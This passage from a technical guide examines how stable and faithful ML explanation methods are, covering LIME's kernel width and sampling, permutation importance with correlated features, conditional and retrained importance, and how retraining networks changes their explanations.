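*ABLE* (2025) requires a useful local explanation to remain stable under both a new random seed and a small change in the input. LIME can fail the second requirement even with unlimited samples. Its coefficients also depend on the number of bins. With ten bins, the applicant at 0.5 gets a coefficient of 1.11 instead of 3.33. With five, the coefficient is 0 because the applicant is in the middle bin, whose average equals that of the others.

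### What the kernel width does

The effect of the kernel width is easiest to see without bins, which the option `discretize_continuous=False` turns off. Let the model be $f(x) = x^2$ and the input be $x = 1$, where the true slope is 2. LIME draws samples $z$ from a standard normal distribution and gives each the weight $\exp(-(z-1)^2/(2\nu^2))$. The weighted samples then follow a normal distribution with mean $1/(1+\nu^2)$. The best straight line through $x^2$ under a normal distribution has a slope of twice the mean, so LIME's slope is

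$$\frac{2}{1+\nu^2}.$$

The table shows this slope for three widths and $R^2$, the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for. The last two columns give the approximate standard deviation of the slope between runs. All the calculations omit the ridge penalty.

| Kernel width | Slope | $R^2$ | Variation, 5,000 samples | Variation, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.97 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
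| 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.69 | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.37 |

Increasing the number of samples from 50 to 5,000 reduces the variation to a tenth but doesn't systematically change the slopes. Both numbers are defaults in existing software. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, uses 50 samples in its version of LIME, so its users can expect much noisier results unless they raise this number.

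The slope is too low here because the library centres its samples on the training mean, not on the input. The option `sample_around_instance=True` centres them on the input, which gives the correct slope of 2 at every width, but only because $x^2$ has constant curvature. For $x^3$ at the same input, the true slope is 3, but sampling around the input gives 3.18 at a width of 0.25 and 5.70 at a width of 3.

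A narrow kernel works well with one column but badly with many, because few random rows are close to the input in every column. For an applicant who is average in all of ten columns, the 5,000 samples have a total weight of about 2,200 at the default width of 2.37, 30 at a width of 0.75, and 0.004 at 0.25. The smaller the total weight, the more the ridge penalty affects the fit. It shrinks the slopes by less than 0.1% at the default width, by about 8% at 0.75, and almost to zero at 0.25. *GLIME* (2023) finds that the sample size needed to guarantee convergence grows exponentially with the number of features and also rises as the kernel narrows.

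With the default bins and enough samples, the kernel width doesn't affect LIME's explanation of a model that adds up the effects of its features. It matters when features interact. Suppose a model with two features returns 0.5 if both features are in the applicant's bins, −0.5 if only the first is, and 0 otherwise. For this applicant, moving the first feature into its actual bin raises the output from 0 to 0.5. At a width of 0.5, LIME gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.21. At the default width of 1.06, the coefficient is −0.16, which has the wrong sign.

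The default width also grows with the number of columns. If the data had 18 more columns that the model never used, the coefficient would be −0.24. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around LIME, instead uses a default width of 25. With 20 columns and the usual bins, even a row that differs from the applicant in every column has a weight of 0.98, so the explanation is hardly local.

### When the coefficients are meaningful

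Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first mathematical analysis of LIME. They assumed a linear model and normally distributed data, and measured distances between the actual values instead of the ones and zeros. As the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficient for feature $j$ then approaches

$$\beta_j = a_j\,(\text{average of } x_j \text{ inside the applicant's bin} - \text{average outside it}),$$

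where $a_j$ is the model's slope and both averages use the kernel weights. This is a rearrangement of their formula. The sampling error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of samples.

According to this result, a feature that the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero. In a test with ten features and the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, LIME gave the eight unused features coefficients close to zero. But it gave about 11.4 to the first feature and −4.1 to the second, even though the model depends equally on both. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient.

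LIME can also give a coefficient of zero to a feature that matters. Changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 reduced the second feature's coefficient to zero. This happens when the weighted samples are centred exactly in the middle of the applicant's bin, because the feature's average values inside and outside the bin are then equal. For example, with standard normal data, an applicant at 0.5 is in the bin from 0 to 0.67. At a width of 0.69, the coefficient is zero whatever the model's slope, and at smaller widths it has the opposite sign to the slope.

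The library's distance rule prevents this failure for linear models, although the choice of bins can still produce a zero, as in the five-bin example. For nonlinear models, the theory is only a guide. Garreau and von Luxburg found that it roughly matched LIME's results for one such model, of house prices, at a kernel width of 1. A neural network may be close to linear only in a small region around the input, and the default kernel gives considerable weight to samples far outside that region.

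They also proved that LIME's linear model generally doesn't reproduce the explained model's prediction at the input, even if the explained model is linear. LIME therefore has no equivalent of SHAP's additivity check. The library returns the linear model's prediction and its $R^2$, and a low $R^2$ or a large gap between that prediction and the explained model's is a reason to distrust the coefficients.

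### Measuring stability with VSI and CSI

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two scores for repeated runs on the same input. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features. If there are $r$ runs, each reporting $p$ features, and $F_a$ is the set from run $a$, then

$$\text{VSI} = \frac{2}{r(r-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{p}.$$

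For example, if two runs select income and debt and a third selects income and age, the three pairs of runs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the VSI is their average, 0.67.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares each feature's coefficients across LIME runs. For each run that selected the feature, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient, then finds the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap. The CSI is the average of these shares over the features.

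Visani and colleagues tested the indices on boosted trees trained to predict loan default, using 56,311 applications from Italian financial institutions. They first cut the data to 20 features, because LIME gave almost equal scores to most features of a model with 100. They then ran LIME ten times per setting, keeping seven features in each explanation. One combination of kernel width and ridge penalty gave consistent explanations for a customer, while another gave a different explanation on each run.

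If ten runs each picked seven of 20 features at random, the expected VSI would be 0.35, so a VSI of 0.5 is poor. A high CSI is easier to get. If the confidence intervals are accurate and two runs estimate the same coefficient, their intervals overlap about 99.4% of the time, whether each run uses 500 samples or 5,000, because smaller samples make the coefficients noisier but also widen the intervals. The spread of the coefficients is therefore worth checking as well.

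### What each remedy gives up

*DLIME* (2019) replaces LIME's random samples with training rows. It groups the rows into clusters, finds the cluster that is most common among the input's nearest neighbours, and fits a linear model to the rows in that cluster. Every run gives the same result. But if the training data contain few rows near the input, the linear model may approximate the original model poorly there. Even very different applicants also get linear models fitted to the same rows if they are assigned to the same cluster.

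Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, keep the random sampling and use a statistical test to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs. This takes more computing time, especially when two features are nearly tied, because halving the gap between their scores roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to separate them. A larger sample also doesn't remove the effect of the kernel width. In the $x^2$ example, it would only make the estimate of 1.28 at the default width more precise.

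*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) chooses the width instead. The user sets a target for $R^2$, such as 0.9, and the program searches for the widest kernel that meets it. In the $x^2$ example, this would be a width of 0.43, which gives a slope of 1.68. The search took 123 and 147 seconds for two people in a health survey with 79 features. It gave them different kernel widths, so their coefficients describe neighbourhoods of different sizes.

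OptiLIME assumes that a wider kernel makes explanations more stable and less accurate. Visani and colleagues confirmed this on a small data set with one feature, using CSI to measure stability. But in the $x^2$ example, the narrowest of the three kernels gives both the best fit and the least variation, so the trade-off does not always hold. The advice from Visani and colleagues to drop the ridge penalty is easier to accept, since the predictions contain no random noise for the penalty to smooth out. Without the penalty, though, the fit at very small widths would depend on only a few rows.

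Bayesian versions of LIME start from a prior belief about each coefficient and update it with the samples. In BayLIME, each coefficient is a weighted average of its prior value and the value estimated from the samples. If the two have equal weight, the variation between runs halves, but the explanation also moves halfway towards the prior. This is an improvement only if the prior is good. Ordinary ridge regression is a special case in which the prior value of every coefficient is zero.

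BayesLIME reports a range of plausible values for each coefficient, and the user can add samples until the range is narrow enough. The range shows uncertainty that a single number leaves out, but it applies to only one kernel width. A user who gets a narrow range around 1.28 at a width of 0.75 could not tell from it that a width of 0.25 gives 1.88.

### Repeated runs on a neural network

*ITL-LIME* (2025) compares several of these methods on a deep neural network. It uses the Jaccard coefficient to measure the overlap between the features selected in repeated runs.

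| Method | Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 |
| US-LIME | 0.91 |
| S-LIME | 0.97 |
| ITL-LIME | 1.00 |

Two feature lists of equal length with a Jaccard coefficient of 0.79 share about 88% of their features, so LIME's instability here is noticeable but not extreme. S-LIME removes most of this instability. US-LIME, another variant, changes how LIME chooses its samples.

ITL-LIME scored 1.00 for repeatability because it uses real rows, including some from a related data set, instead of randomly generated ones. DLIME also scored 1.00 but matched the models' behaviour less closely, so repeatability alone is a poor basis for choosing a method. BayLIME scored 0.97 and 1.00 in two tests on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, so these scores are only indirect evidence about neural networks.

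In their tests on event logs, Yaacov and colleagues found that LIME's stability also depended on the attributes of the data set, so a stability score from one data set is a poor guide to another.

### Images and text

LIME's features are words for text and segments for images. Segments, also called superpixels, are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. LIME hides some of the features and fits its linear model to ones and zeros that mark which are still present. The library has different defaults for each type of data.

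| Setting | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √columns | 0.25 | 25 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| Maximum features | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |

The widths for images and text are equivalent because the text version multiplies its distances by 100. The image version hides each segment with a probability of one half. With 100 segments, nearly every sample hides between 35 and 65 of them, so the linear model describes how the network classifies pictures with much of their content hidden. A sample with half its segments hidden has a weight of 0.50.

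The segments can also change between runs. Unless the user fixes the segmentation algorithm's seed, the library picks one at random, and different segments mean different features. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) therefore keeps the segments fixed when it measures consistency, and averages the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. This isolates the noise from sampling, but a high score does not mean that LIME would highlight the same part of the picture with different segments.

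LIME can be fairly stable when the segments are fixed. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares the rankings of the ten most important segments across ten explanations for each of 100 images. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, LIME scored 0.889. Two variants that fill hidden segments with realistic image content were less repeatable, scoring 0.852 and 0.723, though realistic images may be a fairer test of the network.

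Theory gives some support to both the image and text versions of LIME. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth models, a segment's coefficient is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients average the model's gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the values that the word coefficients approach as the number of samples grows, and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. It does not cover more complex models, such as neural networks.

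By default, LIME removes all occurrences of a word from a text together and closes the gaps. The library's documentation recommends `bow=False` for models that use word order, which includes most modern text networks. With this setting, LIME scores each occurrence separately and puts a placeholder in its place. The standard placeholder is an invented word that probably wasn't in the network's training data, so the output may change because of the placeholder as well as the missing word. The `mask_string` option can replace it with a symbol that the network learned to treat as a missing word.

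## When does permutation importance mislead?

Permutation importance misleads mainly when features are correlated. Shuffling one column then creates rows that could not occur in the data, and the score depends on what the model happens to predict for them. This can make a score too high or too low.

### The calculation and what can break it

Permutation importance is the average rise in a model's loss when one column is shuffled, taken over several shuffles and usually measured on held-out data. More shuffles reduce the noise from shuffling, but not the noise from a small test set. Importance can also be measured on training data and, according to scikit-learn, a feature that is important on training data but not on held-out data may be making the model overfit.

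Permutation importance changes one column at a time, so it usually works where KernelSHAP runs out of memory. For the network with 5,000 columns, 1,000 held-out rows take up 40 MB, whereas KernelSHAP needed 48 GB to explain one case. Five shuffles per column require 25 million predictions, about as many as 21 KernelSHAP explanations require.

Some runs still fail because scikit-learn's function uses the model's own `score` method by default, and a wrapper around a PyTorch network often lacks one. The user can avoid this by supplying a scoring function, which must return a higher number for better predictions. If it returns the loss, the most important features get the most negative importance scores. ELI5, another explanation library, has a separate function for models from outside scikit-learn.

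Permutation importance can miss every feature's effect if it uses the wrong metric. Suppose 5% of borrowers default and a model never gives anyone a default probability above 50%. With the usual 50% cutoff, its accuracy is 95%. If shuffling never pushes a probability above the cutoff, accuracy stays the same and every feature scores zero. Log loss would reflect the changes in the probabilities.

Shuffling one column of an encoded category can also create impossible rows. If "rents", "owns" and "has a mortgage" are equally common and each has its own column of zeros and ones, shuffling only the "owns" column gives 44% of rows either two housing statuses or none. Shuffling the three columns together in the same order, or shuffling the original column before the pipeline encodes it, avoids this.

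### Two identical columns

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, with a variance of 1, and that the outcome is $y = x_1$. The models $f = x_1$, $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ all predict every real row perfectly. The table shows how much shuffling raises their mean squared error.

| Model | Shuffle $x_1$ | Shuffle $x_2$ | Shuffle both in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
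| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| $3x_1-2x_2$ | 18 | 8 | 2 |

For the first model, shuffling replaces $x_1$ with an independent value $x_1'$, and the average of $(x_1' - x_1)^2$ is twice the variance, or 2. The second model halves this difference, so the average square is a quarter as large, or 0.5. The third model triples the difference for $x_1$ and doubles it for $x_2$.

The second model's scores add up to only 1, although the two columns together are worth 2. With ten identical columns and a model that averages them, each column would score 0.02, and the ten scores would add up to only 0.2. A reader could easily conclude that none of the columns matters. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), which applies permutation importance in a mathematical study, warns that shuffling one of two collinear features may barely affect performance because the model can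 get similar information from the other.

Correlation can also inflate the scores, as it does for the third model. Its large coefficients cancel out on real rows but not after one column is shuffled. Only the last column of the table is the same for all three models.

### Rows unlike the training data

A neural network trained only on rows where $x_1 = x_2$ gets no information about the right output when they differ. On rows where they differ, it could behave like any of the three models above, or more irregularly. Predicting for such rows is extrapolation, which *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2026) describes as straightforward for parametric models, such as a linear formula, but challenging for nonparametric ones.

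Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, describe a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) has a less obvious case. One of its features is log₁₀(size / (width × length)), calculated for each image. If shuffling size makes an image's value ten times larger, this feature should rise by 1, but it stays the same.

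Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the first version of the 2019 paper. They simulated ten features and a linear outcome. Features $x_1$ to $x_5$ had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients from 0 to 1.5. They trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units, and a linear model on 2,000 rows.

When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three models. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked them above the other three features with the same coefficient for the forest and the network, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for the linear model, but that model had an advantage because the true relationship was linear, even far from the data.

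More training data helped only partly. Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so both should have ranked below the features with a coefficient of 1. Larger samples corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the two features still ranked too high on average with 5,000 rows.

To find the cause, they trained 100 networks on data in which only $x_1$ affected the outcome and $x_2$ was correlated with $x_1$. The networks' predictions varied much more from one network to another on rows far from the training data than on rows close to it. Squared error is positive whether a prediction is too high or too low, so these fluctuations add to the importance of $x_2$ instead of cancelling out. In random forests, by contrast, $x_2$ looks relevant because predictions far from the training data depend partly on it.

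Permutation importance correctly describes how a given model responds to shuffled rows, and in this sense the scores of 18 and 8 for $3x_1 - 2x_2$ are accurate. Hooker and colleagues accept this. They criticise using the scores to learn about the relationship in the data, not using them only to audit a fixed model. But even an auditor should ask whether the model's behaviour on impossible rows matters to anyone.

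*TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for scores that extrapolation has inflated. In its simulations, correlated features scored much higher under ordinary shuffling than under shuffling that preserved the correlations, while independent features scored similarly under both.

### Conditional, grouped and retrained importance

Conditional permutation keeps a column's relationship with the other columns and shuffles only what they can't predict. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, train a random forest to predict column $j$ from the rest. They shuffle the forest's errors among the rows and add them back to its predictions:

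$$\tilde{x}_j = \hat{x}_j + \text{shuffled}\,(x_j - \hat{x}_j).$$

For example, if the forest predicts an income of 40,000 for an applicant who earns 46,000, the error is 6,000. If the applicant receives another person's error of −2,000, the new income is 38,000, which is still plausible given their other details. This works less well if errors are much larger for high earners than for low earners, because a low earner could end up with a negative income.

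Grouped permutation shuffles several columns together, so it preserves the relationships among them. Drop-and-retrain importance trains a new model without a column and measures how much worse it predicts than the original. The table compares the methods for two normally distributed features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, where the outcome and the model are both $x_1 + x_2$.

| Method | Question it answers | Rise in squared error | Extra work |
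|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | How much does this model's loss rise if one column becomes unrelated to all the others? | 2 for each | none |
| Grouped permutation | How much does this model's loss rise if the whole group becomes uninformative? | 7.6 for the pair | choosing the groups |
| Conditional permutation | How much does this model gain from what only this column contains? | 0.38 for each | one model per column to predict it from the others |
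| Drop and retrain | How much worse is a new model without this column? | 0.19 for each | one retraining per column |

Conditionally permuting a feature measures nearly the same thing as dropping its column and retraining the model. The second feature predicts 81% of the variance of the first. A model retrained without the first feature loses only the remaining 19%, whereas conditional permutation replaces that 19% with an unrelated error of the same size, which doubles the loss. Hooker and Mentch prove this factor of two for linear models.

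Both methods give each of the identical columns a score of zero, whichever of the three models the user has. The user can remove one column without raising the squared error, but removing both raises it from 0 to 1. Hooker and Mentch recommend testing correlated pairs by removing or shuffling both columns and then retraining, because separate scores don't measure the joint effect.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) regards the low conditional scores as a serious underestimate. Whether they are too low depends on what the reader wants to know. A hospital deciding whether to pay for another blood test needs to know what the test adds to the ones it already has, which is what a conditional score measures. But someone who wants to know which measurements a diagnosis depends on would be misled if two tests that measure the same thing both scored zero.

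The same paper points out that conditional permutation can still cause extrapolation. Some versions shuffle a column only among rows with similar values in the other columns. When there are many columns, few rows are similar in all of them, so the groups have to be broader. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes other restricted methods, one of which uses knockoffs, synthetic columns that imitate the real ones and their correlations. Chamma and colleagues warn that even small errors in the knockoffs' distribution can cause large errors in the scores.

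Retraining a neural network without each column in turn takes a lot of compute. The retrained networks also start from different random weights, so a small drop in accuracy may come from the random seed rather than the missing column, and each comparison needs several training runs. The scores measure how well the training procedure can do without a column, rather than how the deployed model uses it.

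Another option is to shuffle the column and then retrain, which keeps the number of inputs the same. Hooker and Mentch compared this with ordinary permutation importance for random forests that predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under the ordinary method but quite unimportant after retraining. Someone who selected features by the ordinary ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, possibly harming later analysis. The size of the effect may differ for a neural network.

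Another option is to replace the column with values drawn conditionally on the other columns, then retrain the model. Hooker and colleagues later describe this as "essentially the gold standard". It also takes the most work, because it needs both a model of the column and a new predictive model.

### Tests on neural networks

Chamma and colleagues compared ordinary and conditional permutation on deep networks. They simulated 300 rows with 100 features in ten blocks, and varied the correlation between features within each block from 0 to 0.8. The outcome depended on one feature from each of the first five blocks. They tested whether each feature's importance was greater than zero, aiming for 5% false positives among the irrelevant features.

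As the correlation increased, ordinary permutation gave too many false positives, while conditional permutation stayed within the target. Both methods still ranked the relevant features above the irrelevant ones almost equally well. In a second experiment, with 50 features, a correlation of 0.8 and between 100 and 1,000 rows, only conditional permutation met the target for all five types of outcome, though ordinary permutation ranked the features almost as accurately.

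More test data doesn't solve the false-positive problem. Suppose the outcome is $x_1$, a nearly identical column $x_2$ is irrelevant, and training produces the model $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$. On real rows, its predictions are almost perfect. Shuffling $x_2$ raises the squared error by about $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$, however many test rows there are. With enough rows, this small rise will be statistically significant, and $x_2$ will wrongly appear to matter.

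These results seem to conflict with those of Hooker and Mentch, who found that permutation importance ranked correlated features too high in their networks. But Chamma and colleagues checked whether relevant features ranked above irrelevant ones, while Hooker and Mentch compared the order of features, most of which were relevant. Ordinary permutation importance may therefore be good enough to find the strongest features in a network, but not to decide which of them matters most or whether a weak one matters at all.

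The simulations also suit the conditional method because their features are normally distributed. The errors in predicting one column from the others therefore have the same spread for every row, as the shuffling step assumes. Real data often break this assumption. The proof that the test controls false positives applies only as the training and test sets become very large.

### Time series and the Explanation Reliability Index

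Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, conclude that permutation importance is unsuitable for time series. Their Explanation Reliability Index converts the average distance $\Delta$ between explanations, before and after a small change, into a score:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

The changes include input noise, redundant features and different training checkpoints. For time series, $\Delta$ is the distance between explanations of consecutive time steps. The table shows the published values for brain recordings (EEG), activity recognition from motion sensors, and hourly electricity load in Norway. The last method, MCIR, is the paper's own.

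| Method | EEG | Activity | Electricity load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.875 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.948 |
| Permutation importance | 0.475 | 0.418 | 0.937 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It is unclear whether these numbers are distances or reliabilities. Sengupta and colleagues label them as values of $\Delta$, a distance, so higher should be worse. For integrated gradients on EEG, they convert 0.024 into a reliability of 0.977. But for integrated gradients on electricity load, they report a reliability of about 0.95, which is close to the unconverted table value of 0.949. If 0.949 is a distance, the reliability is only 0.51.

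The reported numbers don't support Sengupta and colleagues' conclusion about permutation importance, whether those numbers are distances or reliability scores. If they are distances, permutation importance is much less stable than the gradient methods on EEG and activity data. If they are reliability scores, it is the most stable of the four standard methods on those data sets. Sengupta and colleagues describe both as non-sequential classification tasks. On electricity load, the one clear time series, permutation importance is within 0.012 of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, so it is about equally stable on either reading.

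Ordinary permutation importance also gives one score per feature for a whole data set, so it doesn't give separate scores for consecutive time steps. In their theoretical analysis, Sengupta and colleagues define a local version that redraws a feature's value for one input. They attribute its instability to variation between shuffles, but they used only ten shuffles per feature and didn't test whether more would reduce the instability.

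The comparison with MCIR is unfair. According to a footnote, its zero distances between consecutive explanations hold "by construction" and were not measured. Yet Sengupta and colleagues also describe MCIR as depending on the input. If its scores changed with the input, those distances would not be exactly zero throughout three data sets.

MCIR measures how much information a feature provides beyond its correlated neighbours. If two columns are identical, both score zero, even if they determine the outcome completely. This scores well on the index because it counts as correct handling of redundancy. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer that always returned the same numbers would also get a perfect score. If the table shows distances, random scores changed less over time than scores from any of the standard methods.

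Sengupta and colleagues also ran a more informative test of usefulness, in which they trained a linear model to predict electricity load from each explainer's top features. The features from permutation importance gave an $R^2$ of 0.33, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients, 0.61 for SHAP and 0.10 for random scores. This is a poor result for permutation importance, although the features that suit a linear model are not necessarily the ones an LSTM uses. They say that MCIR also did well, but their results table has no figure for it.

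Permutation importance has a more basic problem with time series because neighbouring time steps are often near-duplicates. If a model uses the load from one, two and three hours ago, shuffling only one of these columns creates sudden jumps that were absent from the training data. Shuffling all the past loads together avoids these jumps and measures how much the model depends on load history. Swapping them only between rows from the same hour of day and season also prevents a winter evening's load from being paired with a summer afternoon's temperature.

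## Do equally accurate networks get the same explanation?

Equally accurate networks often get different explanations. Two networks can learn from the same data, reach the same accuracy and make similar predictions while relying on different features. Explanations can therefore change when a network is retrained, and running the explainer with more samples cannot remove this retraining instability.

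### How a new seed changes what a network uses

The random seed determines a network's initial weights, the order in which it processes the training rows, and which units dropout switches off, if it is used. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps and ends at one of many solutions that fit the data about equally well. If two features carry similar information or, in the extreme case, are identical, the data do little to determine how much the network relies on each.

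Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.98, and the outcome is their average plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. One training run produces the model $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$ and another produces $0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$. Their predictions have a correlation of 0.99, and both have a mean squared error of 0.2536, only 1.4% above the best possible value of 0.25. But at the input (1, 1) with background (0, 0), the exact attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.8 and 0.2 for the first model and 0.2 and 0.8 for the second, even though each explanation is faithful to its own model.

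For an unusual applicant with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the two models output 0.6 and −0.6. Equal accuracy over a whole data set therefore doesn't guarantee similar predictions for each person, so anyone comparing explanations from two networks should compare their predictions too.

### The Bank of England study

Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on financial data in *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a Bank of England staff working paper. They trained networks to predict credit card default from the records of 30,000 customers in Taiwan. They kept the training and test rows fixed and used 144 combinations of seed (10, 20, 30 or 40), number of training passes, learning rate, hidden layer size and optimiser. They explained the networks with DeepSHAP.

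Among networks with a test accuracy above 78%, the most important feature was the most recent repayment status in 34% and the customer's sex in roughly 10%. A lender that prefers not to report sex as the main driver could therefore pick another network of similar accuracy, and Kumar and colleagues warn of this temptation.

These shares come from networks that differ in several settings, not only in their seeds. To separate the effects, Kumar and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair of networks from 0 to 100 and estimated how much each changed setting lowered the score. After allowing for the settings, average similarity was 52.8 for explanations and 73.9 for predictions. They conclude that the networks make similar predictions but get different explanations.

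The two averages are not really comparable, because Kumar and colleagues scaled each index separately, with its least similar pair at 0 and its most similar pair at 100. A single pair with very different predictions would raise the prediction scores of all the others. The estimated effect of a new seed on the credit data doesn't support their conclusion either, because the new seed lowered the similarity of explanations by 3.9 points and that of predictions by 8.3.

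The networks were also weak. Their average accuracy was between 78% and 80%, and a model that always predicted "no default" would have been right about 78% of the time. Networks that have learned so little beyond this baseline may vary more in their explanations than strong ones would.

The second experiment supports the conclusion better. Kumar and colleagues used daily returns on 75 large British stocks from 2001 to 2019 and trained two types of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, to predict the returns of one stock. They tested the networks on a calm period (2005–2006) and on the financial crisis (July 2007 to December 2008). Changing the seed lowered the similarity of explanations by 6.4 to 8.0 points, depending on the network and period. It lowered the similarity of predictions by only 1.1 to 3.9 points, and only one of the four drops in prediction similarity was statistically significant.

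For comparison, they fitted logistic regressions to the credit data and linear autoregressions to the stock data. The logistic regressions were about as accurate as the networks, and their coefficients hardly changed between settings. This is a good reason to consider the simpler model, but the test was easy, because logistic regression with a given penalty normally has a single best solution, which every solver that runs to completion finds. New training data could still change the coefficients, especially for the six monthly bill amounts in the Taiwan data, some of which are correlated at about 0.95.

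### New training data and settings

Lenders usually retrain on new data as well as with a new seed. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested this broader kind of change on tabular data by repeatedly drawing a new random split into training and test rows, refitting the models and comparing the feature rankings. They also tested clustering and dimension reduction, where they added noise to the data as well.

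For classification and regression, they compared 14 measures of feature importance. Six are specific to models such as the lasso, random forests and XGBoost. Five are for neural networks, including DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. The other three work with any model: Shapley values, permutation importance and occlusion, which measures how the output changes when a feature is hidden. They summed local attributions over the training rows to get global scores, and left out LIME because it explains single predictions.

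Gan and colleagues found that the interpretations were often unstable, and notably less stable than the predictions. No method was consistently the most stable across data sets. The study found no association between the accuracy of the predictions and the stability of the interpretations, so a high test score is not evidence that a model's feature ranking would be stable under retraining.

*An Empirical Study on the Stability of Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, by Shin, Aleithan and colleagues, gives more detail on single predictions. Using data from 32 releases of nine Java projects, they explained why models flagged particular files as likely to contain bugs. They used a tuned version of LIME and a method called BreakDown, which adds features one at a time and records how the prediction changes. They fixed LIME's random seed and removed strongly correlated features, which left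 22 to 27 per model. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked features stayed the same after three kinds of change.

| Change | LIME | BreakDown |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the training data to balance buggy and clean files | 61% | 71% |
| Replacing logistic regression with another type of model | 56% | 64% |
| Training on a different earlier release | 52% | 59% |

Two random lists of ten from 22 to 27 features would share 37% to 45% of their entries on average, so LIME's 52% is not far above chance. Among the five models that replaced logistic regression, a neural network gave the most similar explanations and a decision tree gave the least similar. The neural network's overlap was 61% for LIME and 68% for BreakDown.

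These changes are all less arbitrary than a new seed. Balancing the classes changes how common bugs appear to be, and another release contains different code, so it may be reasonable for a model to rely on different features afterwards. Shin and colleagues compared different types of model only on files for which both predicted the same class, but the predicted probabilities can still be quite different. The study still shows that removing strongly correlated features is not enough to keep explanations the same when a team changes its training setup.

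A survey asked 14 graduate students whether they agreed that the original and changed explanations gave them the same understanding of a prediction. Between 10 and 12 disagreed, depending on the type of question.

### Why no fixed ranking can suit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties that a user might want from a feature ranking:

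- It is faithful to a model if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof makes one assumption about the models, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. Under this assumption, for any two features in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce one model in which the first feature is more important and another in which the second is.

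Income and debt ratio could be such a pair. A complete ranking must put one above the other. If it puts income higher and is stable, it also does so for the model that relies more on debt ratio, which makes it unfaithful to that model. If it puts debt ratio higher, it is unfaithful to the other model. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful.

Faithfulness and stability, as defined, conflict even without completeness. A ranking that reports a tie is not faithful to either model, because it doesn't put the more important feature first. Ties solve the problem only under a weaker standard of faithfulness, which lets a ranking omit a model's order but never reverse it.

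Whether equally accurate networks get the same explanation depends on the data and the training procedure. Suppose that income and debt ratio are interchangeable in the population, meaning that swapping the two columns would leave the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged. If a network relies mainly on income, swapping the connections from its income and debt ratio inputs produces a network that relies mainly on debt ratio and has the same expected error. Standard random initialisation treats all inputs alike, so training is equally likely to produce either network. Any fixed ranking of the two features is therefore wrong for half of the networks.

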